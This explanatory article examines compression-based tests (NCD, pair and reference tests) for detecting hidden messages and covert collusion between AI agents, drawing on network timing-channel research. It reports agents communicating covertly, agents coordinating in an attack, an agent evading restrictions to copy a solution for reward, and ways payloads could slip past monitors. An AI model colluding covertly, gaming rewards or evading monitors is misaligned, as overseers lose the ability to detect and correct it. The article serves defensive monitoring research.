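# Detecting hidden information flow in AI agent outputs with data compression

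## Hidden messages in AI outputs and the idea of finding them with compression

A data compressor such as gzip shortens a file by finding patterns in it. Two files with material in common take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, and the saving is a rough measure of how much information they share. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi list uses that range from building family trees of languages to detecting plagiarism in students' programs. The same method might help monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent's output can contain *hidden information flow*, meaning information that the output passes on but that a reader of its plain meaning would not notice. Few experiments have applied compression to agents directly, so much of the evidence on whether this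 works comes from other fields.

Suppose a coding agent writes a progress report for the engineer who supervises it. The report looks ordinary, but its wording carries hints that a later copy of the agent can use and the engineer cannot see. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar illustration, in which reasoning notes encode tips for passing difficult software tests. In earlier experiments, language models showed a limited ability to reason in simple encodings when told to, and they got worse at it as the text became more complex.

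*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a scenario in which two agents bid for rival suppliers in a procurement auction. The agents settle who wins each round, and at what price, through the phrasing and timing of their bids, and every single bid looks defensible. Ghanem has not measured this yet, and the results in the paper are placeholders. For *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) built a simulated auction in which two sellers had private instructions to coordinate through the wording of ordinary remarks.

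An answer can also contain information that it shouldn't, such as part of the solution file for the test a model is taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar case from its training runs, in which an agent asked to recreate a software package got past restrictions to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

The same account explains why unauthorised communication between agents is now a practical worry. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for distributing software packages, although OpenAI had not enabled any contact between them. Agents did so again in July, during security evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports that roughly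 1,200 agents on the main message board produced more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not learn of its significance.

The agents did all this without disguising their messages. The ones that OpenAI and METR have published are in rough but recognisable English, and the problem was that nobody was watching the place where the agents put them. A compressor would have helped little. The incident is evidence that agents will talk to each other when it helps with their tasks, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they expected someone to read their messages.

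### The prisoners and their warden

Researchers usually describe hidden communication through a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will stop the exchange if he suspects anything. Encryption alone would not help, because an unreadable letter would make him suspicious. The prisoners need to hide the plan in letters that look like family news.

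The innocent-looking letter is the *cover*, and the escape plan inside it is the *payload*, measured in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. *Steganography* means hiding a payload in a cover so that nobody suspects it is there. The warden's task is *steganalysis*, which Ghanem defines as detecting a hidden channel, without decoding it, from the statistical properties of whatever carries it. The warden only has to notice that the letters differ from what two prisoners with nothing to hide would write.

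Prisoners could also leave the text of their letters unchanged and signal through something that nobody regards as a means of communication. This is called a *covert channel*. A standard example is the timing of data packets on a computer network. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds the condition that the two parties violate the system's security policy but stay within their access rights. OpenAI's agents met that condition when they posted on the main board, because they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, as METR notes.

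Anwar and colleagues put the auditor of a language model in the position of Simmons's prison warden. The warden let messages through because he hoped to slip in forgeries, and a company lets its agents' messages through because it wants the agents to get work done. But most compression tests need a collection of text known to contain no hidden messages. An auditor of AI agents may not have one comparable to the many ordinary letters a prison warden has read.

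### From shortest programs to compressed files

The theory starts from an ideal compressor, which would replace a string x with the shortest program that prints x without any input. The length of that program is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K(x). If x is "ab" repeated half a million times, a one-line program prints it, so K(x) is small. If x is a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n−k bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^k of all n-bit strings has a program that saves more than k bits. Fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

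*Conditional complexity*, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. If y is a copy of x, the program need only print its input, and K(x|y) is a small constant however long x may be. *Algorithmic mutual information* is the number of bits that one saves by describing two objects together:

K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

Here K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. If x and y are copies of the same essay, this program is barely longer than the shortest one that prints a single copy, so the mutual information is nearly all of K(x). The mutual information between two separate records of coin tosses is almost certainly close to zero.

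No program can compute K(x) for every x, so in practice a real compressor is used instead. The *compressed size* C(x) is the length of x after compression. The repeated string shrinks to very little, the coin tosses hardly shrink at all, and a good compressor stores two copies of an essay in little more space than one. C(x) is also an upper bound on K(x), up to a constant, because the compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that prints x. A small compressed size therefore proves that a file has structure, but a large one doesn't prove that structure is absent, because the compressor may have missed the pattern. For example, gzip compresses encrypted text about as poorly as coin tosses, even though a short program containing the key and the original message might print it.

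To compare two files, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi join them end to end into one file, xy, and define C(y|x) as C(xy) − C(x), the extra space that y takes once x is already there. The information in x about y is then C(y) − C(y|x). Substituting the definition gives

C(x) + C(y) − C(xy)

which is the practical counterpart of algorithmic mutual information, subject to the errors that real compressors introduce.

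A count of bits is hard to interpret without knowing how large the files are. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi point out that two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases are very different if they differ in 9,000 of them, whereas two nuclear genomes of three billion bases with 9,000 differences are nearly identical. They therefore divide by the size of the larger compressed file, which yields the *normalized compression distance*, or NCD:

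NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − m) / M

Here m is the smaller of the separate compressed sizes, C(x) and C(y), and M is the larger. A value near 0 means one file adds almost no information to the other, as with two copies of the same file. A value near 1 means neither file helps compress the other. Some compressors, including gzip, occasionally give values slightly above 1.

A short hidden message can have very little effect on the NCD. Suppose one agent's messages compress to 10,000 bytes and another's to 12,000. If the joined file compresses to 22,000 bytes, the two share nothing and the NCD is exactly 1. If it compresses to 21,000, they share 1,000 bytes and the NCD is about 0.92. If they share only a secret agreement of 20 bytes, and the compressor detects all of it, the joined file compresses to 21,980 bytes and the NCD is about 0.998. Two agents discussing the same auction will probably change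 the score much more, and Ghanem's bidders need only a few bits to coordinate.

### What the monitor compares, and what it has to hold

With the coding agent's progress report, the monitor may have only one document and not know what the payload is. It can run a *single-text test*, which compresses the output and checks whether it shrinks unusually well or badly for its length. A payload may make the wording more repetitive, so that it compresses better, or more random, so that it compresses worse. To know what is unusual, the monitor needs a *control set*, a collection of outputs produced under the same conditions with nothing hidden in them.

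Anwar and colleagues think this requirement rules out the test for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. To assemble a benign collection, one would first have to know which samples are benign, which is what the test is supposed to determine. Normal reasoning also varies from model to model, so a control set from one may not suit another. They reproduce an oddly worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code. A compressor could confirm that the passage is odd, but not which of the two it is. The objection is weaker in an experiment, where researchers can produce innocent runs on purpose, as Denamganaï did by running ten markets without any collusion alongside the others. However, such runs may not resemble what agents write in real use, and the less they do, the less useful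 they are as a control set.

For the bidding agents, the monitor needs a *pair test*, which compresses two outputs separately and together to check whether they share more information than comparable innocent pairs do. The monitor must have both outputs and a control set of pairs matched in subject and setting. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi caution that NCD picks up whichever similarity dominates, which may have a cause the investigator did not expect. For example, two sellers of the same goods who write about the same prices in the same hour will share many phrases without colluding.

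A pair test needs no access to the models, which is useful when the agents belong to different companies. In that setting, Ghanem's monitor cannot see anyone else's model or private instructions. It has only messages, tool use and timing, often with gaps. However, comparing the agents' texts may be the wrong test. If a seller uses a remark to tell its partner to hold a price, the hidden message will show up in the partner's price but perhaps not in its text. Detecting this would require comparing one agent's words with the other agent's actions.

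For the copied software package, the monitor can use a *reference test*, which checks whether an output shortens the description of a known secret or held-out dataset. If s is the secret and x the output, the test measures the saving C(s) − C(s|x). When the submission is a copy, the compressor needs hardly any extra space for the original once it has seen the submission, so the saving is nearly all of C(s). The monitor must have the secret, which an outside auditor often will not. It also needs control outputs from agents that had no access to the secret, because two programmers who independently write software for the same purpose will still share many function names and standard routines. This is the most promising of the opening cases for a compressor, because the monitor knows what it is looking for and the payload is an entire program, whereas the bidders may exchange only a few bits.

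### Detection rates and false alarms

Each of these tests produces a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of hidden-message cases that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a monitor. In Denamganaï's experiment, a monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, including the 20 that contained a covert code, so it had no false positives and no detections. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion.

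A common way to choose the threshold is to fix the false positive rate in advance. Ghanem proposes rates of 1% and 0.1%. For a 1% rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of the control set exceeds, and the detection rate is the share of outputs with hidden messages that score above it.

Many papers also report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hidden-message case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

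A detector with an excellent AUROC can still be useless in practice if hidden messages are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a hidden message, and a detector catches all of these with a false positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC is at least 0.99. Among a million outputs, it flags the 100 that contain hidden messages, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't, so about 99% of its alarms are false. Even at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms for 100 real ones.

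The same detector's alarms are far more reliable when investigators already have reason to suspect the outputs. If one output in ten carries a payload, then 1,000 outputs give 100 real alarms and nine false ones. Screening all of an agent's output requires a much lower false positive rate, and demonstrating one takes a large control set. If the detector raises no false alarms on 300 innocent outputs, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 innocent outputs with no false alarms.

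## How compressors estimate shared information, and where they mislead

A pair test scores two outputs by C(x) + C(y) − C(xy), the space a compressor saves by storing them in one file. This score estimates K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), which no program can compute. The error can be large, and the score can be too high or too low.

Suppose a compressor misses some of the structure in x, so that C(x) = K(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the excess. Apart from a constant, the excess is never negative. Doing the same for y and for the joined file gives, up to small terms,

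C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y) + e(x) + e(y) − e(xy)

The estimate adds the compressed sizes of x and y and subtracts the compressed size of xy. Each compressed size is an upper bound on a complexity, which it exceeds by some error e. The estimate is therefore too high if e(x) + e(y) is greater than e(xy), and too low if it is smaller, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the shared information.

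A compressor can easily overestimate or underestimate shared information. Let x and y each be the first million decimal digits of pi. A short program prints them, so they can share at most a few thousand bits. A compressor doesn't find the rule behind the digits and needs about 415,000 bytes for one copy. If its memory is large enough, it then stores the second copy in very few extra bytes. The estimate is therefore about 3.3 million bits, which is hundreds of times too high. Now let x be a record of a million coin tosses and y the same record with heads and tails swapped. Either string determines the other, so they share about a million bits, but gzip finds hardly any matching passages and the estimate is close to zero.

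### No program approximates the ideal distance

A computer can approach K(x) from above by running all possible programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length falls over time and eventually reaches K(x), although nobody can tell when it has. A quantity that a program can approach from above in this way is *upper semicomputable*, and one that a program can approach from below is *lower semicomputable*.

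The ideal version of the NCD, NID(x,y), has neither property, as Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2010) proved in *Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable*. It uses Kolmogorov complexities in place of compressed sizes, dividing the larger of the conditional complexities K(x|y) and K(y|x) by the larger of K(x) and K(y).

Comparing a string with itself shows that no program can approximate NID from above. K(x|x) is a small constant, so NID(x,x) is roughly 1/K(x). If a program could produce falling estimates that converge to 1/K(x), their reciprocals would be rising estimates of K(x). Combined with the falling estimates of K(x) described above, these would close in on K(x) from both sides and make it computable, which it is not.

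*The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) gives a short proof that the distance cannot be approximated from below. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates that converge to the distance. For any large n, some pairs of n-bit strings are more than 1/2 apart, so the program could search through all pairs until its estimate for one of them passed 1/2. Given either string in that pair, one could read n from its length, rerun the search and obtain the other, so the numerator of the distance is bounded by a constant. The denominator grows without limit as n increases, because specifying n takes more and more bits. For large n the distance must therefore be close to zero, which contradicts the estimate of more than 1/2.

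Bauwens and Blinnikov also show that, for any fixed error below 1/2, no semicomputable function approximates the ideal distance to within that error on all pairs. A function that ignores its inputs and always returns 1/2 is already within about 1/2 of every possible value, so no semicomputable function can guarantee a meaningfully smaller error. This limit applies to every real compressor because all computable functions are semicomputable.

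The theorem covers the worst case over all possible files. Terwijn and colleagues suggest that natural data may contain only regularities that a good compressor detects, and none like those in the digits of pi, but they add that nobody can prove this. Their suggestion is plausible for ordinary prose but fails for an encrypted payload, which a compressor can't distinguish from noise. How well an estimate works therefore has to be measured for each kind of data.

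### Four conditions for a compressor

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi set out what a compressor must do for the NCD to behave like a distance. They call a compressor *normal* if it meets four conditions:

- Idempotence: C(xx) = C(x), and an empty file has compressed size zero.
- Monotonicity: C(xy) ≥ C(x).
- Symmetry: C(xy) = C(yx).
- Distributivity: C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz).

Idempotence makes the distance from a file to itself zero, and monotonicity keeps distances nonnegative. Symmetry makes the distance from x to y the same as from y to x. Distributivity ensures that going from x to y through a third file is never shorter than going directly. If z is empty, distributivity also gives C(xy) ≤ C(x) + C(y), so the estimate of shared information cannot be negative. The conditions can be off by an error that grows with the logarithm of the file's length in bits. For a one-megabyte file, that logarithm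 is about 23, so the permitted error is some small multiple of 23 bits.

Cilibrasi and Vitanyi expected any reasonable compressor to pass. Borbely (2015), in *On normalized compression distance and large malware*, tested bzip2, LZMA, PPMZ and zlib, a library that uses the same method as gzip, on standard collections of test files, the largest about 51 MB. All four failed idempotence, because the gap between C(xx) and C(x) grew much faster than the logarithm. They all passed monotonicity, and swapping the order of two files changed the compressed size by at most a small multiple of the logarithm. Distributivity held for LZMA and zlib, but bzip2 and PPMZ clearly violated it in one or two cases.

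### Windows, blocks, dictionaries and contexts

The failures of idempotence follow from how each program searches for repetition. gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier occurrence and the number of characters to copy. The pointer can reach back at most 32 KB, a range called the *window*. In the file xx, each passage in the second copy of x is exactly the length of x away from its match in the first. If x is longer than 32 KB, these matches are all outside the window, and the second copy takes as much space as the first.

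bzip2 cuts its input into *blocks* of up to 900 KB and compresses each one separately. Within a block it sorts all rotations of the text and keeps the last character of each, which tends to bring identical characters together. Hahne (2013), in *Choosing Compressor for Computing Normalized Compression Distance*, gives the example of "ananas", which turns into "snnaaa". Runs of the same letter then compress well. Distance within a block hardly matters, but a passage in one block is no help with a copy in the next.

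LZMA uses pointers, as gzip does, but searches a *dictionary* of many megabytes. Its final coding step is also more precise and can encode a symbol in a fraction of a bit. In Borbely's tests, the compressed size of a second copy jumped at around 8 MB. Borbely attributes such failures to the dictionary filling up before the compressor reaches the second file.

PPM, the method behind PPMZ and PPMD, predicts each character from the few that precede it, the *context*, and uses few bits for characters that it predicted well. It has no window or blocks. If the current context is new, it falls back to a shorter one. PPMD uses a context of six characters by default. The same six characters may have occurred in many places with different continuations, so the predictions for a second copy are good but not certain, and the copy still takes some bits to encode.

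Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, computed the distance from a file to itself, which should be zero, for files of different sizes. Black summarises their figures in *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*. With gzip, the distance stayed between 0 and 0.1 for small files but rose rapidly above 0.9 once they exceeded 32 KB. With bzip2, it was 0.2 to 0.3 even for files that fit into one block. With PPMZ, it stayed between 0 and about 0.10 at every size. Cebrián Ramos's later thesis, *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (2007), gives the practical rule that the combined length of the two files must stay within the range the compressor can handle.

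Black came across the problem while comparing catalogue descriptions of criminal cases in Ecuador's national archive, grouped by decade. The text for 1781–1790 had about 39,000 words and took up 231 KB. Its distance from itself was 0.975 with gzip's method, 0.288 with bzip2 and 0.002 with LZMA. With gzip's method, three other decades scored slightly closer to this text than it did to itself. bzip2 and LZMA sensibly scored neighbouring decades as closer than distant ones. The scores for the closest neighbours were still 0.85 and 0.88, so clearly related texts can score fairly close to 1.

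In a harder test than comparing identical files, Hahne generated random strings of 1 KB to 1,024 KB and paired each with a copy in which every byte had a set probability of being replaced at random. gzip failed at 32 KB, as expected. bzip2 worked up to 450 KB, where the joined file fills one block, and then got steadily worse until it failed completely at 900 KB. Length had no effect on PPM or LZMA.

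The number of changed bytes mattered as well. With gzip, bzip2 and PPM, the distance was near 1 once about half the bytes had changed, although the other half were identical. At that rate the unchanged stretches average only two bytes, too short for a pointer to save space. With LZMA the distance kept rising almost in proportion until about nine-tenths of the bytes had changed, probably because LZMA has short codes for reusing a recent pointer distance, which suits a copy with scattered changes. An agent that rewords a text thoroughly could have much the same effect as Hahne's random replacements, in which case the choice of compressor would matter a great deal.

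### What file size does to a real classification task

Borbely tested whether these faults matter in practice on 500 samples of Android malware from four families. The classifier used one randomly chosen reference file per family and assigned every other sample to the family whose reference was nearest by NCD. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Many files were far larger than gzip's window or bzip2's blocks, and the largest was 15.4 MB.

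| Compressor | All files | Only references under 200 KB | All files under 200 KB | All files, best rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA | 59.7% | 82.5% | 75.9% | 64.3% |
| PPMZ | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75.9% | 48.4% |
| zlib | 33.3% | 29.2% | 37.9% | 43.3% |
| bzip2 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% | 52.2% |

With small files, bzip2 went from the worst of the four to the best. zlib stayed poor, probably because 200 KB is still six times its window. LZMA did slightly worse when all files were small than when only the references were, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Differences of a few points mean little, since each result depends on four randomly chosen reference files. The percentages for the small files match 26, 22 and 11 correct answers out of 29, so that test set may have been tiny.

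The last column comes from two ways of bringing similar passages closer together before compression. Both cut the two files into chunks. *Interleaving* alternates the chunks, while *NCD-shuffle* places each chunk next to the most similar one from the other file. Interleaving raised bzip2's accuracy from 29.8% to 46.4%, and shuffling raised it to 52.2%. Interleaving lowered zlib's accuracy at every chunk size, to as little as 13.1%, but shuffling with small chunks raised it to 43.3%. When Borbely used five references for each family, the best rearrangement raised bzip2 from 55.2% to 75.2% and zlib from about 30% to 74.8%. These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because Borbely tested several chunk sizes on the same samples and reported the best result.

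A second test used 500 samples from three families of Windows malware, all under 4 MB. Joining the files without rearranging them gave 92.2% with bzip2, 90.7% with LZMA and 89.1% with PPMZ. Only zlib gained much from rearrangement, going from 50.5% to 83.9%. Besides their size, the Android files may have been harder because Android packages are zip archives. Most of their content is already compressed, so a second compressor finds little to match except components that are identical byte for byte.

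Agents mostly write text, and any of these compressors can handle a single bid or progress report, which is only a few kilobytes long. The log of a long agent run can easily exceed gzip's window and may exceed half of a bzip2 block, so LZMA is safer for such logs. A monitor could also interleave two agents' logs by time, which should work better than Borbely's fixed chunks because it would put each message next to its reply.

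### Artefacts in short and formatted text

Short outputs avoid the size limits, but gzip's overhead and rounding can distort their estimates. gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to every file. Compressing two texts separately adds these bytes twice, while compressing them together adds them once, so texts with nothing in common appear to share 18 bytes, or 144 bits. Colluding bidders may need to share only a few bits. gzip's output also comes in whole bytes, and rounding alone can shift the estimate by several bits.

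A larger distortion comes from the language the texts share. A compressor starts each file with no information about English. Once it has processed x, it can encode common words in y as pointers back to x, which saves space for almost any two English texts. In short messages, common vocabulary can account for most of the score.

Unequal lengths can also raise the NCD, making related outputs look unrelated. Suppose a message compresses to 500 bytes, a long report compresses to 50,000, and the report contains the whole message word for word. The joined file compresses to about 50,000 bytes, so the NCD is (50,000 − 500) / 50,000, or 0.99. Yet compressing the two together saves about 500 bytes, the full compressed size of the message. When one output is much longer than the other, the monitor should use the saving itself or divide it by the smaller compressed size.

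The order of the files can matter too. Suppose x and y are 20 KB each, and a phrase at the start of x also appears at the end of y. In xy the two occurrences are nearly 40 KB apart, beyond gzip's window, but in yx they are next to each other. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi mention a suggestion to use the smaller of C(xy) and C(yx), but they used C(xy) alone in their own experiments because the differences they observed were small. Small differences could matter to a monitor that is looking for a few bytes, and compressing both orders as a precaution takes little extra computation.

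Shared templates are probably the biggest problem for agents. Two agents that call the same tools produce the same field names, brackets and status messages, and this repetition can easily outweigh a hidden message. *Context Steering* (2025) notes that the similarities a compression distance detects are often hard to match to the task. A monitor can remove fixed text before comparing outputs, just as Cilibrasi and Vitanyi removed composers' names and titles from music files.

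Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2015) clean text more drastically in *Discovering Dataset Nature through Algorithmic Clustering based on String Compression*. They replace the most frequent English words with asterisks, one for each letter, so that the remaining words keep their positions. In their earlier work, this could improve the grouping of texts by similarity. They also found that long PPM contexts suit collections where word order matters and short contexts suit those where keywords matter. But cleaning is risky when looking for hidden messages, because an agent could encode a bit in the choice between "that" and "which", and the asterisks would erase part or all of the signal.

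Compressors work on bytes, so their results also depend on how a file encodes its characters. The thesis by Cebrián Ramos compares versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and *Don Quixote* in several languages. The same Serbian text got different similarity scores in Latin and Cyrillic letters, which the thesis attributes to Cyrillic letters taking up one or two bytes. Agents' outputs mix several encodings. In base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as plain letters and digits, a sentence takes one of three forms depending on where it starts in the data. Converting everything to one encoding solves this, but it also removes payloads hidden in invisible or lookalike characters. A monitor can run the test on both the raw and the converted text.

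### Calibrating a pair test

The best control pairs come from the same models doing the same tasks, with outputs of similar length, when the models have no opportunity or reason to hide anything. The monitor processes these pairs with the same cleaning steps, compressor and file order as the suspected pairs.

Where such runs are scarce, the monitor can make more pairs by shuffling. Suppose sellers A and B have taken part in 20 auctions. Their messages form 20 true pairs and 380 mismatched ones, such as A's messages from the third auction with B's from the seventh. The mismatched pairs have the same templates and writing habits, but they cannot contain a deal struck within a single auction. If true pairs consistently save more space than mismatched ones, something specific to each auction links the two sellers. That link may be innocent, such as the same prices, so a test for collusion has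 to correct for this shared context. Shuffling also misses a code that the sellers fixed in advance and use in every auction, because the mismatched pairs contain it too. Detecting such a code requires control runs without collusion. The 380 pairs are also far from independent, since they reuse the same 40 sets of messages.

Using several compressors helps because a result that appears with gzip, LZMA and PPM is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one program. But each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor runs four and raises an alarm when any of them passes a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the overall rate can be as high as 4%. Setting each threshold for a 0.25% rate keeps the total at or below 1%. The monitor has to fix the thresholds before it examines the suspect outputs and should check them on a second set of control pairs. Otherwise it can keep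 adjusting the cleaning and the compressor settings until something looks suspicious.

Take an invented example. The messages of one bidder compress to 1,600 bytes, those of another to 1,650, and the joined file to 3,050. The saving is

1,600 + 1,650 − 3,050 = 200 bytes

and the NCD is about 0.88. Two hundred bytes are 1,600 bits, which seems a lot for supposed rivals to share. In the control set, however, the average saving is 190 bytes, with a standard deviation of 15. The suspect pair is only 10 bytes above the average, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the control scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of innocent pairs score at least as high. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be about 225 bytes, so the monitor raises no alarm.

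With the same invented numbers, suppose two bidders share a secret agreement of 20 bytes and the compressor detects all of it. The average score for such pairs rises from 190 to 210, still below the threshold, and the monitor would flag only about 16% of them and miss the rest.

Pooling many pairs makes a small excess easier to detect. If 36 independent pairs from the same two bidders save 200 bytes on average, the standard error of that average is 15/√36, or 2.5 bytes, so the 10-byte excess over the control average of 190 is four standard errors. Chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about three times in 100,000. But this calculation treats the control average as exact, when with 100 control pairs it is uncertain by about 1.5 bytes. Pooling also makes any mismatch between the controls and the suspects look more significant. If the suspects' messages had a slightly longer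 shared template that saved an extra 10 bytes, the same excess would appear.

### A guarantee when the innocent distribution is known

The monitor can limit false alarms without a control set if innocent outputs follow a known probability distribution P. The ideal code for such data uses −log2 P(x) bits for the output x, so likelier outputs get shorter codes. Another code may be shorter for a particular x, but the chance that any lossless code fixed in advance saves t bits or more on an innocent output is at most 2^−t.

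The proof takes a few lines. Let L(x) be the length in bits that the code gives to x. For every code that a program can decode unambiguously, the sum of 2^−L(x) over all possible x is at most 1, a result known as the Kraft inequality. If the code beats the ideal length by at least t bits, then L(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) − t, which rearranges to

P(x) ≤ 2^−t × 2^−L(x)

Adding this up over all outputs for which it holds gives a total probability of at most 2^−t × 1.

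*Universal Codes as a Basis for Time Series Testing*, by Ryabko and Astola, describes a family of statistical tests built on this idea. The basic test rejects the innocent explanation when the code saves more than log2(1/α) bits, which keeps the false positive rate at or below α. For a 1% rate, the threshold is about 6.6 bits. They stress that this limit on false positives holds for any lossless code, including ordinary file compressors.

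Suppose an agent has to include a long random identifier in its messages, with every bit a fair coin toss. All identifiers of n bits are equally likely, so −log2 P(x) = n. The chance that gzip shortens such an identifier by t or more bits is at most 2^−t, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits. gzip's fixed overhead doesn't weaken this bound, because it only makes savings harder to achieve. Choosing the best of four compressors afterwards does weaken it, to 4 × 2^−t.

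The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure any detections. An identifier containing an encrypted payload would look as random as an ordinary one, and no compressor would shorten it. For detection, Ryabko and Astola rely on *universal codes*. The length per symbol of these codes approaches the best possible for any source whose statistics are stable and can be learned from a single long sample. With such a code, the share of missed cases goes to zero as the sample grows, provided that the suspect source's statistics also meet these conditions and differ from P. *The time-adaptive statistical testing for random number generators* (2020) uses the same result to check whether generators are truly random. The result is of limited help with a two-kilobyte message because it doesn't specify how long the sample has to be.

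The guarantee does not extend to the usual pair test, which uses C(x) + C(y) in place of the ideal length for innocent data. A compressor can make both terms too large, so the apparent saving can be too large as well. Ryabko and Astola's independence test avoids this. It treats two sequences as one sequence of paired symbols and compares the compressed length of the pairs with the *empirical entropy* of each sequence, a measure of unpredictability calculated from how often each symbol follows the ones before it. Empirical entropy doesn't overstate the length in the way a compressor can. The false positive rate is again at most α.

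This requires each pair of symbols to depend only on a known number of preceding pairs, and the two sequences to line up step by step. Bids in successive rounds and the timing of packets might come close to meeting these conditions. Prose does not, because a word can depend on something several pages earlier, and the tenth word of one message has no particular connection to the tenth word of another.

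For prose, P is unknown. A language model can approximate P because it assigns a probability to any text, but small errors add up. Suppose an ordinary compressor fits an agent's innocent style better than the assumed P does, by 0.05 bits per character. Over 2,000 characters it beats P by 100 bits, and the formula gives odds of one in 2^100 against a text that contains nothing hidden.

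## Evidence from covert channels in network traffic

Network security researchers have used compressors to look for hidden messages since the 2000s. They usually target *timing channels*, covert channels in which the sender encodes the message in the delays between data packets. Encryption often hides the packets' contents, so the monitor has only the delays to analyze. A monitor that suspected AI agents of signalling through the timing of their bids or tool calls would have similar data. However, control sets are easier to collect for network traffic than for agents, so detection rates from this field probably overstate how well the method would work on agents.

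### Compressing the delays between packets

In *Network Covert Channels*, Cabuk (2006) built a timing channel and a compression test to detect it, and later published the test with Carla Brodley and Clay Shields. The sender and receiver divide time into equal intervals, and the sender transmits a packet during an interval to signal 1 or stays silent to signal 0. With 0.06-second intervals, the channel carried about 17 bits per second between Purdue and Georgetown universities, and about 98% of the characters arrived correctly.

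The delay between two packets in this channel is a whole number of intervals, apart from *jitter*, the random variation in how long packets take to arrive. For example, the bits 1001 produce a delay of three intervals. The delays therefore cluster around a few values, while delays in web traffic vary widely.

gzip works on strings, so Cabuk had to convert the delays into text. He removed delays longer than one second, which mostly come from users pausing, and rounded the rest to two significant digits. He then replaced the zeros after the decimal point with a letter, so that 0.0247 seconds became A25 and 0.00247 seconds became B25. If he had left the zeros in, short delays would have compressed better simply because they contain more zeros. The score for a window of 2,000 delays is the length of the string divided by its compressed length. This is a single-text test in which a high score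 is suspicious.

The channel with 0.06-second intervals had a mean score of 6.76, compared with 3.27 for web traffic. Lengthening the intervals to 0.08 seconds raised the score to 7.01, and shortening them to 0.04 seconds lowered it to 5.76, probably because the same amount of jitter distorts short intervals more than long ones.

To measure error rates, Cabuk used 20 recordings of each kind of ordinary traffic from the New Zealand Internet Exchange. Cabuk set the threshold at two standard deviations above the mean score of ten randomly chosen recordings, then tested it on the other ten. The table shows averages over 100 such splits.

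| Ordinary traffic | False positive rate | Missed, 0.04 s channel | Missed, 0.06 s channel | Missed, 0.08 s channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| File transfer (FTP) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UDP | 9% | 63% | 2% | 0% |

The UDP protocol sends packets as soon as they are ready, without adjusting to network conditions. When the network is stable, UDP's delays are also regular and compress well. This raises the threshold, so most windows from the fastest channel fall below it and are missed. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations above the mean cut misses from 63% to 19%, but raised the false positive rate to 12%.

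The false positive rates are high for a monitor that screens a lot of traffic. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 2% of innocent windows would exceed the threshold. Cabuk expected training on more than ten recordings to lower the rates.

Two features of the experiment probably made detection easier. The payload was an English passage of only about 170 characters, so Cabuk probably had to repeat it to fill 2,000 delays, and gzip compresses repetitive data well. An encrypted payload would not have repeated in this way. The covert and ordinary traffic also came from different networks, so differences between the networks may explain part of the gap in scores. Cabuk acknowledges the mismatch but thinks it matters little apart from its effect on jitter.

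### When ordinary traffic dilutes the signal

In these first tests, each suspect window contained only covert packets. Cabuk then replaced part of each window with a block of ordinary traffic. When web traffic made up 25% of each window, the compression test still missed none of them. At 50%, it missed 95% of the windows from the 0.04-second channel, 92% from the 0.06-second channel and 74% from the 0.08-second channel. With file transfers, a 25% share was enough for the test to miss 52% of the windows from the fastest channel. With UDP traffic, a 10% share was enough for it to miss 71%.

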